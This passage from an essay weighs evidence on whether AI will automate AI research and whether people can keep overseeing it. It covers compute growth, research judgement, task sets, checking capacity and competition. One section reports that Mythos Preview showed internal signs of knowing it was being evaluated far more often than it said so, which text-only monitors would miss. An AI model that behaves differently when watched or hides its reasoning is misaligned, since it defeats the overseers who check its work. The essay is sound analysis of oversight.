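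Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Under Redwood Research's formula, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. To double the pace of progress, researchers would have to work 5.3 times as fast if experimental compute stayed on trend, but only about three times as fast if it doubled.

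Anthropic's staff reported even larger gains, of up to twelvefold, in an informal Slack poll in October. Tadepalli doubts such figures because, if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to use the best models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. But GPT-5.2 is also useful, so this figure leaves out any speedup it already provided.

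Anthropic could largely settle the point by publishing how fast its experimental compute has grown since October 2025, a figure METR may already have seen. If growth stayed on trend, Tadepalli should expect automation sooner. If it doubled relative to trend, the AI Futures Project should move its forecast dates later.

### Whether judgement is learnable

The AI Futures Project treats research judgement as a quantity that rises along a scale. In the median run of its restricted model, AI's judgement matches the median researcher's by September 2026. Narayanan considers creativity a much harder case, because nobody has a clear test for it. People can improve how they think about a problem while working on it and come back better prepared after a night's sleep, but Narayanan argues that current models can't. Narayanan calls these ideas hypotheses and wants experiments to test them.

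Existing tests mostly show models doing well when a task has a score and badly when they must decide what counts as an answer. A useful test for 2027 would repeat the work on unpublished papers with perhaps twenty projects, without telling reviewers which papers came from AI. If reviewers accepted the agents' papers as often as people's, Narayanan should expect a smaller role for human judgement. If they rejected nearly all of the agents' papers while scores on well-defined tasks kept rising, the AI Futures Project should stop extrapolating from those scores.

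Failure would be weaker evidence than success, however. Toner and colleagues warn that AI may show little progress on the most senior research work, such as setting direction, until shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how quickly models move from engineering to running experiments and then to proposing them. How a company divides its chips could also be informative, since managers who give more to experiments designed by AI than to those designed by people presumably trust the AI's judgement.

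### Whether the leftover tasks run out

Toner and colleagues describe several ways automation might proceed. AI could automate a growing share of a fixed set of tasks until none are left. Some tasks could resist automation and hold back everything else. Or the set could keep expanding as people find new work that progress requires and AI can't yet do.

Narayanan's view of software engineering is closest to the expanding set. In the talk, Narayanan divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the engineer understands well enough to take responsibility for. Coding was about a third of the work. If AI reduced that third to nothing, engineers would work 1.5 times as fast. But Narayanan thinks the other parts may be growing, and if they grew by half, the gain would disappear.

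Anthropic's index of automation could help settle this disagreement, but only if the company also tracks how its researchers spend their time. Suppose AI leads 90% of the tasks on the 2026 list by the end of 2027. If researchers then spend most of their week on work that wasn't on the list, the set of research tasks has grown, and the AI Futures Project should be less confident in extrapolating from the index. If they have little left to do except approve results, Narayanan should be less confident that the remaining work will keep people in control.

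Even if AI leaves people plenty of work, that doesn't guarantee they will supervise its research. A researcher could spend all week dividing computer chips among teams and never check a result.

### Whether checking can keep up

Lermen's ratio of 10,000 to one counts everything the agents write, including reasoning that nobody needs to read once the result is known. People can also learn a lot from a small random sample, however much the agents write. The ratio is therefore a good reason not to try to read everything, but a weaker reason to think people can't oversee the work.

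But summaries and samples only work if the evidence behind them is reliable. Lermen cites tests in which Mythos Preview mentioned being under evaluation in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity found signs that it was aware of being evaluated in 29%. A monitor that read only the model's words would have missed most of those cases. Future models may write even less of their reasoning in readable language, since researchers are developing methods that let models reason without it.

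Narayanan expects people to move from building systems to evaluating them, and thinks automating peer review would give away control over the direction of research. Better tools could help people stay in the loop. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) call for "white box" agents that show their sources, methods, assumptions and uncertainties. They argue that coding agents help programmers partly because the agents write source code that people can read. Agents that produced only finished programs would be more likely to replace programmers. For white box agents to keep people involved, companies would have to choose them even if opaque ones scored better.

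The best evidence would be the share of planted errors that a company catches, measured every few months as agent output grows. If people and their monitors still caught 80% of serious errors after a tenfold rise in output, Lermen should be less worried. Narayanan should doubt that checkpoints are enough if the share fell from 80% to 30% despite heavy investment. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could run such a test within a year, if the companies let them publish the result.

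### Whether rivals push people out

Companies might take people out of the loop even if people could keep up. Toner and colleagues expect competition to drive developers to automate as fast as they can, including those who dislike the consequences. Unger and Narayanan reply that full automation is one direction among several and that AI has no built-in tendency towards it. Both can be right, because a company may be free to keep people involved and still feel unable to do so unless its competitors do the same.

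The pressure depends on how much a company loses by falling behind. If automated research gave the leader an advantage that rivals could not overcome, a company that fell even slightly behind might never catch up. Tadepalli sees evidence against this in Google DeepMind, whose public models caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic after many people thought it could no longer compete. Tadepalli concedes that its unreleased models may still be weaker, so the recovery shows only that a lead in public models can close quickly.

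Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capability research is a small test of whether such delays survive competition. The company adopted the wait while it was at or near the front, when waiting was relatively easy. If it keeps the wait for a year after a rival clearly overtakes it, people who think competition always ends such delays should reconsider. If it drops the wait within weeks, Narayanan's case for the human bottleneck would depend much more on governments requiring companies to keep one.
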